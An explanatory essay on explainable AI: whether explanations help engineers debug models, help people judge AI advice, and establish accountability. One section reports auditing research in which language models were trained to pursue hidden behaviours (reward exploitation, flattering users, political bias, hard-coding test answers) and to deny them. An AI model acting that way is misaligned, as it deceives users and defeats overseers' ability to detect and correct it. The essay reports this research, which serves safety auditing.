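# Can an AI system's explanations improve its operation or settle who is responsible for harm?

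## What is a machine's explanation, and what is accountability?

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, why an AI system produced a particular output. This is difficult because most modern systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules someone wrote down, and what they learn may be stored in millions of interconnected numbers. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) traces the term to the 1980s and 1990s, when engineers wanted to understand their systems well enough to repair and improve them. Lawmakers took an interest later, once companies and public agencies had begun using machines to make decisions about people. They wanted to protect the people affected and to have a way of holding somebody to account.

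These purposes call for different explanations of the same refused loan. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. The bank's automated system turns her down. An engineer at the bank wants to find a cause that can be fixed, such as the model receiving a balance that was six months out of date. The applicant wants grounds to contest the refusal or, failing that, something she can change before she applies again. If she sues, the judge wants a fact that bears on fault, such as whether the score depended on her race, or whether the bank knew its balances were out of date and used them anyway.

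Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, observed that computer scientists mostly wanted explanations for debugging, while scholars of law and ethics wanted them to test whether a decision was lawful and to clarify liability. They themselves started from the person refused, who may want to understand the decision, contest it or learn what to change. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that nobody can say what counts as an adequate explanation without knowing who has a claim to it and why. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, goes further and argues that whether a text is an explanation at all depends on what the reader already knows and is trying to do, so a printout of the model's formula may explain a good deal to an engineer but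 nothing to an applicant. A law that only orders companies to "explain" therefore leaves open who the explanation is for and what it should help them do.

### The kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. One of the most widely used methods, SHAP, splits a single score into a baseline and one contribution per input:

f(x) = E[f(X)] + Φ₁(x) + … + Φ_d(x)

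Here f(x) is the applicant's score, E[f(X)] is the average score over all applicants, and each Φ is the contribution of one of the d inputs. In an invented example, the average score is 0.60 and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. Age adds 0.02, income subtracts 0.03 and the account balance subtracts 0.21. The applicant's score is therefore 0.38, so the bank refuses the loan, and the refusal appears to be mostly due to the balance.

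Such a list does not, in general, show what would happen if an input changed. Günther and colleagues give the case of a doctor who uses SHAP on a model that predicts heart disease. Among patients similar to hers, the contribution of age rises with age, so she concludes that her patient would get a higher risk score if he were older. In their example, his score actually falls. The contributions of other inputs, such as chest pain on exertion, can also change when age changes, and a plot of age alone leaves those changes out. The doctor's inference is reliable only if the model is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate functions of one input each, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), plus a constant. Few models in practical use are additive, though some come close within a group of similar people.

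A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the decision to come out otherwise. In the loan example, the bank would have lent if the account had held $14,000 instead of $4,000. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal version as the smallest change to the inputs that yields the other result, with everything else held constant. The explanation covers only how the output depends on the inputs, so a bank can give it without disclosing the model. It can also help the applicant decide what to do next. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of such methods, distinguishes that question from why the bank refused, and "your credit score was too low" answers only why the bank refused. The advice holds only if the bank is still using the same model when the applicant reapplies.

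She may also read more into the counterfactual than the bank has promised. If she raises her income to $55,000, saves $5,000 a year and reapplies after two years, she is assuming that a balance above $14,000 will work as well as exactly $14,000, and that being 34 with a higher income won't prevent approval. Both assumptions can be false if the model's boundary between approval and refusal is jagged, even though the counterfactual is formally correct. Günther and colleagues prove that a person can't reliably learn anything about the model from a counterfactual unless it holds across some region, around either the suggested change or the applicant's present position. Their remedy relies on the bank, which can inspect the boundary and should state the range within which its advice applies.

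Attributions and counterfactuals are computed after the decision, usually with a separate method, so researchers call them post-hoc explanations. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also explain their own output in ordinary words, and such an explanation is called a rationale. Suppose the bank has a language model read applications and draft decisions. The model might first write that the applicant's savings would cover only a few months of repayments, then recommend refusal. Reasoning written before the answer is called a chain of thought. Alternatively, the model might recommend refusal first and write a paragraph about savings only when a clerk asks for the reasons. Each word a language model produces depends on the words before it, so the reasoning can affect the answer only if it is written first. In either case, the text doesn't guarantee that savings had anything to do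 with the refusal.

What should any of these be able to tell us? Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, approached the matter from the explanations that courts already demand of people, and recommended as a starting point that the law ask the same of AI systems. They list three questions for an explanation to answer:

- Which factors mattered most in the decision?
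- Would changing a particular factor have changed the outcome?
- Why did two similar cases receive different decisions?

On their account, a tester can often answer these questions from outside by varying the inputs and watching the output. To learn whether race affected the refusal, the tester resubmits the same application with only the race changed. If the result changes, the law may need nothing more, and whether the fault lay in the training data or the algorithm becomes an internal question for the company's engineers. They acknowledge two complications. A model that never receives a person's race may infer it from shopping records, so leaving race off the form does not guarantee that it had no effect. The approach also works best when everyone knows beforehand which factors to test, and in litigation the parties often learn this only after the harm.

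### True explanations and convincing ones

Any of these explanations may misdescribe the system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the system arrived at its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For instance, developers have trained text generators on explanations written by people, then used the generators to explain a model's decisions. The generators learn to produce text like the explanations they were trained on, but nothing ensures that this text reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of the prediction,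 and believes the explanation.

They also describe an imaginary system that answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly led to each answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random but sensible-looking words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People who use the system do better than they would without it because the highlights help them tell right answers from wrong ones, even though they don't show how the system reached its answers. An explanation can therefore improve the decisions of people who rely on it while completely misdescribing the system. An investigator who took the highlights as evidence of why an answer was wrong would learn nothing about the actual cause.

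A reader cannot detect the problem by studying the explanation, either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as erasing the input that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. If the bank blanks out the balance and the score hardly moves, the balance was probably not what mattered. Such tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

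An explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because it simplifies and so must lose something. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it should instead be judged on whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or set of inputs. How faithful it needs to be also depends on who is using it. An engineer who checks every hint against the system can work with a rough guide. A court considering a single refusal needs a more faithful explanation, because a method that is right about most refusals may be wrong about this one.

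*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as something the explainer wants. A bank that has to defend turning down a customer, for example, has an obvious interest in making its explanation convincing. The paper lists persuasion among the usual reasons people explain things, along with teaching and assigning blame, and concludes that building AI explanations to be plausible is an ethical issue.

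### Causes and justifications

Even a faithful explanation may not satisfy the judge, because it gives a cause, and the law often requires a justification. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. The cause of the refusal might be that a balance of $4,000 put the score below the threshold. The justification would be that people with small reserves default more often and that a prudent bank may decline them. If the score had actually depended on the applicant's postcode, this justification would be just as sound, but it would not be the reason she was refused a loan.

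Lawyers use the term reason-giving for the practice of supplying both. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that much of its value comes from its effect on the person who decides. An official who must write down reasons slows down, thinks about appeal and reputation, and tends towards decisions he can defend. A prediction model is under no such pressure. They conclude that explanations addressed to the people affected do little to make automated decisions more just, secure due process or respect human agency. They add that these explanations are good at lending authority to the decision, which is dangerous when the explanation may be unreliable or manipulative. I find no gap in this argument as it applies to the model, but it doesn't apply to the bank in the same way.

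Knowing they will have to defend refusals in public still puts pressure on managers, who can retrain or withdraw the model.

### Accountability and liability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability more narrowly than political speech does, where the word can stand for almost anything good about an institution. He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan case the actor is the bank, and the forum could be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine or an order to pay damages, or informal, such as bad publicity. Bovens insists that they be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Transparency alone is not enough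 for a similar reason, since a bank could publish its entire model without any particular body examining what the bank had done.

Under this definition, the methods described above only supply material for the actor's account. Somebody else has to provide the forum, ask the questions and impose the consequences.

Bovens wrote about officials and public organisations, and an AI system fits the role of actor badly. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) accept that such a system lacks the legal personhood to be a real actor, but propose treating it as a "proxy actor" for auditing purposes, with its rationales serving as its account. They acknowledge that a rationale may be unfaithful, but argue that a forum judges the explanation it receives and never has access to hidden processes, whoever is explaining. That is a fair description of forums, but a forum can punish an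 official it catches giving a false account. An AI system has no money to pay a fine, and switching it off harms only the organisation that was using it. The paper's experiments also showed that, in three language models, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) could suppress self-interested justifications or bring them out. Whoever configures the system therefore influences the account, and a person or an organisation has to answer for it.

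It can be hard to tell which actor to hold to account. In the refused applicant's case, a developer built the model, the bank deployed it and another firm may have supplied the data. Bovens discusses the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot easily tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. A forum can avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account, which requires little knowledge of what happened inside it. Bovens considers it fairer to judge each individual by his or her own contribution, but this requires a great deal of such knowledge. Explanations therefore matter more as a forum moves from judging the organisation towards judging individuals.

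Liability is narrower still. It is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. Liability may follow when a forum has passed judgement, but accountability and liability do not always occur together. A bank might explain itself to an ombudsman, receive a public rebuke and owe the applicant nothing. Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, a company may owe compensation however good its explanation is.

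The case for machine explanations rests on two claims. The first is that they improve operation, because they help engineers find and repair more faults and help people judge when to follow a system's advice. The second is that they help assign responsibility, because they give courts, regulators and the people affected usable facts about why a harm occurred. Better results would establish the first claim even if the explanations were only partly faithful, but assigning responsibility requires an explanation that is true of the particular decision that caused the harm.

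## Do explanations help engineers find and fix faults?

An explanation can help an engineer guess what is causing a fault in a trained model. She has to guess, and then test the guess, because the model has no faulty line she can find and read, as she could in a conventional program.

Suppose the bank refuses a customer who has $15,000 in his account, and a feature attribution gives his balance as the main reason. Since $15,000 should count in his favour, the engineer checks what the model received and finds a balance of $4,000, six months out of date. She resubmits the application with the correct balance and every other input unchanged. If the score now rises above the lending threshold, the old balance caused the refusal. She repairs the system that supplies the balances, then reruns the refused application with a batch of others, because a repair can introduce new faults.

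The resubmission confirms the fault, whereas the attribution only gave the engineer a reason to check the balance first. If the score had not changed, she would have tried another idea. Engineers can therefore tolerate some bad explanations when debugging, as long as each test takes little effort. An explanation is useful if the engineer finds the true cause sooner than she would have by studying the model's mistakes. Researchers have to test this by comparing people who have explanations with people who don't.

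### Snow and source tags

The best-known success involves a classifier that researchers deliberately made faulty. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a feature attribution method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the classifier on similar inputs. To test LIME, they trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background.

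They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Twelve students mentioned that the classifier might be using snow, and ten trusted the classifier to work in the real world. After the students saw the same photographs with LIME's highlights, 25 mentioned snow and only three trusted the classifier.

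That is a large change, but the experiment had no comparison group. The students looked at the same ten pictures and answered the same questions twice, so some might have thought of snow on a second look even without the explanations. Nearly half had already suspected snow from the two mistakes alone.

Another experiment in the same paper included a repair. A classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94.0% on posts it had not seen before. It scored only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, because it had learned to use authors' names and parts of message headers. When the researchers removed many such words by hand, the score on posts fell to 88.6% and the score on web pages rose to 69.0%. Anyone who compared only the scores on posts would have chosen the original version, which did worse on web pages.

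Ribeiro and his co-authors then asked online workers with no training in machine learning to read LIME's explanations of the worse classifier and mark words the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the exercise twice with new workers. Accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never saw, improved over the rounds. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so about 11 minutes of work over three rounds produced a much better classifier. But all the workers had explanations, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done with only the posts and the classifier's answers.

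Three years later, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. They tested two image classifiers on a public collection of photographs. The two recognised horses about equally well, scoring 80.5% and 81.6% on a standard measure of precision. To see which parts of the image each had used, they applied a feature attribution method that works backwards through the model, layer by layer, to divide the output among the pixels.

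The researchers displayed the shares as a heatmap. For one classifier, a neural network, the heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider. For the other, an older type of model, it was brightest on a small tag in the bottom left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

The researchers followed up on the heatmap by editing pictures. They cut the tag out of a horse picture, and the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

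Nobody had noticed the tags in the horse pictures for almost a decade, until a heatmap gave somebody a reason to look. Lapuschkin and colleagues take the delay as clear evidence that engineers cannot find such faults by observing a model's behaviour. The evidence is weaker than that, because the delay may only mean that nobody had looked at the pictures carefully.

People also miss things when they read heatmaps. The neural network in this study had a fault of its own, which the researchers overlooked when they inspected its heatmaps by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software extended other pictures to a square by repeating the pixels at their borders. On photographs of aeroplanes this produced bands of plain blue, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers noticed this only after a computer had grouped heatmaps with similar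 patterns. When they changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly.

### Tests with planted bugs

Successes like these are more likely to be published than cases where a heatmap didn't help. To learn how often explanations reveal a fault, researchers have to plant faults themselves, so that they know which faults are there. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and tested whether a range of feature attribution methods revealed them.

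Attributions did best when the fault was a misleading background. The researchers pasted every bird in the training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained model matched 97% of test backgrounds to the right label, "bird" or "dog", with no animal present, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background. All the attribution methods gave weight to the background, and their maps closely matched the expected one, with similarity scores from 0.78 to 0.98 (1 means identical).

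The explanations were poor at revealing wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training pictures, then compared the maps for a mislabelled picture with those from a model trained on the same picture with its correct label. The maps were very similar, scoring from 0.73 to 0.99. This is probably because a map shows which parts of the picture affected the model's output, and a dog occupies the same pixels whatever its label.

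The third bug was an accidental reset of the model's learned numbers, which ruins its predictions. Several methods produced almost the same map before and after the researchers reset the upper layers. The fourth was giving the model a kind of picture it had not been trained on. The maps could again look much like those from a model trained on the right kind of picture, so an engineer who judged by eye might see nothing wrong.

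Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw pictures, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the model. They firmly rejected models with wrong labels or reset numbers, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. When the model relied on backgrounds, which the maps revealed, median ratings were 2 or 3 depending on the method, and some testers still recommended it. The researchers acknowledge that dog breeds are easy for people to check. Testers might have had to rely more on the maps in an unfamiliar task.

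### Faults that nobody suspects

The researchers in the background test knew where to look, but an engineer usually doesn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. A feature like this, which goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task, is called a spurious signal.

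The researchers trained models to rely on a signal (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They classed a model as defective if adding the signal to a picture made the model put it in the associated category more than 85% of the time, and as healthy if this happened less than 10% of the time for each of the three signals. They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model.

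When a picture contained the tag, a defective model's attribution maps highlighted it reasonably well. On hand X-rays, their similarity to the expected map was between 0.65 and 0.81. But the healthy models' maps also highlighted the tag, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61, although those models weren't using it. An engineer who trusted the maps would have raised false alarms. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers were looking for it.

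When the picture contained no tag, the maps didn't show that a tag mattered. For three of the four methods, the maps of defective models differed somewhat from those of healthy ones. But an engineer who has only the defective model has no healthy one to compare it with, and the maps don't show what to compare.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some were told which spurious signals to watch for. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, lists of the most influential training examples, or scores for how much the output depended on a concept chosen in advance. Among those not warned, the median rating of a defective model was 4 out of 5 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations, so the explanations lowered their confidence in the model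 but didn't lead them to reject it. Among those warned, only the people who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

A fault is easier to find with explanations if the engineer already suspects it. If she suspects that the system relies on the tag, she can choose X-rays that contain it, ask for the explanation of the right category and include "tag" among the concepts to score. Otherwise she may do none of these things. But once she suspects the tag, she hardly needs an explanation, because she can paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the system's answers change. This is a serious problem for the claim that explanations help debugging, because they work best on the faults that are easiest to test without them.

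*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious signals. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. A good score would show that an explanation contains some information about the fault, but the engineer still has to notice that information and recognise what it means.

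The horse pictures show that this can happen. Nobody had warned the researchers about the source tags, but the tags were visible and appeared in one horse picture in five, so anyone who looked through a few dozen heatmaps was likely to see several.

### Hidden faults in language models

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an engineer testing a change can't rely on a single rerun and has to compare how often the fault occurs before and after the change. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that makes this comparison automatically.

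In one of its cases, Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, misread a function in a short animation script. The function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so for 10 and 2 it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The agent tested the hypothesis that the names "max" and "min", which suggest the limits of a range, caused the error. It renamed them "a" and "b", changed nothing else, and the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

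In another case, a model invented a file name when it called a tool. The agent traced this to a line in the system prompt that required the model to reply with "NO other text". Without that line, the model responded that the file was missing. An engineer can fix such a fault by rewriting one sentence.

A full investigation costs about one or two dollars and ends with the agent writing an explanation of the fault. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong or to leave out important causes, so they rely only on the measured effect of each change to the prompt.

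Some faults are harder to find because a model conceals them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to exploit its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it, and three succeeded. Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. At first the models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so a rationale would have been a useful clue. The researchers then trained them not to admit it. Another AI system acted as the auditor. It could chat with a model and then submit ten guesses about the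 hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The tools that helped most used another language model to write many different prompts, ran the audited model on them and gave the auditor the results without any explanation. The best of these tools raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity had mixed results. Some of them produce explanations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks the activity into features that researchers can label in words. On the models that were easiest to audit, five tools of this type raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

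The individual audits help explain why. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With a tool that generated varied prompts, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder revealed a feature about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

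Misleading evidence can hinder an auditor more than missing evidence does. One tool altered a model's internal activity, which was meant to make its answers more honest. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time investigating those. The auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

### Predicting what the model will do

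Researchers can also test an explanation without waiting for a fault. They give it to a person or another model and measure whether it improves their predictions of what the original model will do. Hong and Roth (2026) used this approach in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* to compare feature attributions with rationales.

They took 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage of text. A small language model answered the first question and supplied an explanation. The predictor, a separate language model, then had to say how the small model would answer the second question. It did this once without the explanation and once with it, and the researchers calculated the gain:

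Δ = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

They repeated the test on three small models. The table gives the gain in percentage points, counting only predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation given to the predictor | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
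| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential single word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Chains of thought helped most, much more than rationales that the same models wrote after answering. Fluent wording added little. A plain statement of the most influential sentence was far more useful than an attribution that another model had polished.

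Hong and Roth tested whether chains of thought reveal how a particular model works by giving the predictor one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict a different model. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama, and by 18.2 points on average for the other two models. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the reasoning contained about the passage, which would help in predicting any competent reader. Faults are usually peculiar to one model, so the remaining 5.8 points matter more to an engineer than the full 24.0. The predictor was itself a language model, and people might benefit differently.

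Karvonen and colleagues ran a test closer to debugging. They gave a predictor the record of an odd behaviour that had not been planted, and asked whether a proposed change to the prompt would make a difference. A change counted as making a difference if it shifted the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it shifted it by at most 15. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Predictors with any of these tools did no better than those that only read the record. This result held for two audited models and for predictors from three companies.

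The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but hardly ever the connection between them. The best-documented tool's output explicitly stated the causal connection in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed.

The same kinds of tool had helped with some of the planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because training a model to have one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of it. In the prediction test, however, the predictor knows the suspected cause from the start, so the test can't show whether a tool would help an engineer notice a cause she didn't suspect, which is where she most needs help.

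### When an explanation saves time

None of these studies timed engineers on the same fault with and without an explanation. AuditBench comes closest, because it limited its auditor's investigation to a fixed amount of text. How much explanations helped there depended heavily on the model.

Explanations have helped when the fault was something the explanation could show, such as a source tag in the corner of a picture, but not a wrong label, which isn't in the picture at all. The people looking also had examples that contained the fault and knew enough about the subject to notice it. Anyone can tell that a line of text is not part of a horse, and online workers could tell that an author's name has nothing to do with atheism, but those workers could hardly have judged which marks on an X-ray matter to a radiologist.

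Explanations can also save time when a model's behaviour is slow to observe. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a neural network that scored better than people at a pinball video game. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The researchers found that the network was moving the ball next to a high-scoring switch and nudging the table so that the ball triggered the switch repeatedly. They argue that spotting this without heatmaps would have meant watching many more games, though they didn't measure how many.

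Explanations save less time when tests are quick and cheap. Karvonen's agent runs between 5 and 15 experiments on each fault for the price of a cup of coffee, so several wrong guesses cost little. An explanation is still useful if it identifies a cause that would otherwise be missed.

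## Do explanations help people judge a system's advice?

A loan officer who doubts an explanation usually can't change an input and run the system again, as an engineer can. She has one application, the system's recommendation to refuse it and perhaps a list of reasons, and she must decide whether to follow the recommendation.

The reasons are meant to help the officer tell good advice from bad. She should find the reasons for correct advice sensible and accept it, but notice something odd in the reasons for wrong advice and override it. The officer and the system would then catch each other's mistakes and make better decisions together than either could alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

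The main obstacle is overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the share of a system's wrong recommendations that people accept. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice.

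A system's explanations can make people follow its advice more often without improving their decisions. Suppose the officer handles 100 applications and the system gives correct advice on 70 of them. The counts in this table are invented.

| Case | Her decision | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right, she follows it | Correct | 56 | 63 |
| Advice right, she overrides it | Wrong | 14 | 7 |
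| Advice wrong, she follows it | Wrong | 12 | 19 |
| Advice wrong, she overrides it | Correct | 18 | 11 |

When the system gives reasons, she agrees with it 82 times instead of 68, but she makes 74 correct decisions either way. Overreliance, the share of the system's wrong advice that she follows, rises from 40% (12 of 30) to 63% (19 of 30).

For a yes-or-no decision like this one, her accuracy is

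accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

where p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice she follows, and b is the share of wrong advice she follows. Suppose that reasons raise both a and b by ten percentage points, so that she becomes more compliant but no more discerning. If the system is right 90% of the time, her accuracy still rises by eight points. An experiment with a very good system can therefore make mere persuasion look like better judgement.

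### Better decisions or more compliant ones

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had apparently made people more accurate. They found that the system would generally have done better on its own. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the system's help, but the system alone scored 87.0%.

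Bansal and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 1,626 people, using systems about as accurate as the people they advised. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw the system's recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words, and for the LSAT questions it was a written argument of at most two sentences. One of the researchers prepared these arguments from a textbook because no automatic method could yet write reasonable ones.

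On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the system scored 84%. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, so they achieved complementary performance. Adding highlights for the predicted answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations brought no significant gain over confidence on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the system's preferred answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

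The researchers also showed people the reasons for a second answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

The explanations would have looked more helpful if judged by participants' opinions instead of their decisions. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw a version of these explanations written by an expert found the system's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A bank that surveyed its loan officers might conclude that explanations were working even though the officers' decisions were no better.

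### Seeing how the model works

People might judge advice better if they could see the whole model rather than just highlighted words. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York flats using a model that multiplied each of two or eight features of a flat by a fixed number and added up the results. Some participants saw those fixed numbers, while others saw only the model's predictions.

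In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its workings hidden, even though following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the flat far too high. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which used typical US prices.

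The reason for the model's mistake was on the screen, but the researchers suspected that the other numbers had distracted people from the flat itself. In their fourth experiment, they added a note to some participants' screens pointing out that the flat was unusual. Among those participants, the difference between those who saw the model's workings and those who didn't nearly disappeared.

A person can predict a model well and still fail to notice when it is wrong. This is a problem for the prediction tests that Hong and Roth used, in which an explanation is good if it helps someone predict the model.

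### Clinicians with a biased model

Medical staff know far more about their task than online workers know about property prices, so they might be better at spotting bad explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and test results, and judged how likely each of three causes was. Without AI, their diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%.

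A standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points when it gave only its predictions, and by 4.4 points when it also showed a heatmap of the X-ray. The researchers also made deliberately biased models. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them.

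Heatmaps appeared to provide a benefit of 2.3 points with the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit or a small harm. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would not make up for the average loss of 11.3 points.

For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps could give a clue by highlighting areas of low bone density, which is common in old people and has no bearing on pneumonia. To use the clue, a clinician had to work out that the highlighted bones meant the model was relying on age, decide that age was a poor reason for the diagnosis, and reach a better diagnosis herself. Few clinicians seem to have done all this, and one who missed the clue might be easier to blame afterwards because she had seen the heatmap.

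Other clinical evidence suggests that heatmaps add little to a prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap, and the last increase was not significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a more hopeful result. When the system misidentified a genetic syndrome from a facial photograph, clinicians' confidence fell nearly three times as far with explanations as without them. However, the estimates are very uncertain, and accuracy followed a similar pattern in both groups.

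### Explanations that make checking cheaper

By 2022 these results had led many researchers to think that explanations could not reduce overreliance unless something forced people to think harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues disagreed, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the likely benefit, and that most explanations in earlier experiments had saved them little effort. If reading the reasons takes as long as doing the task, people may reasonably skip both and accept the answer.

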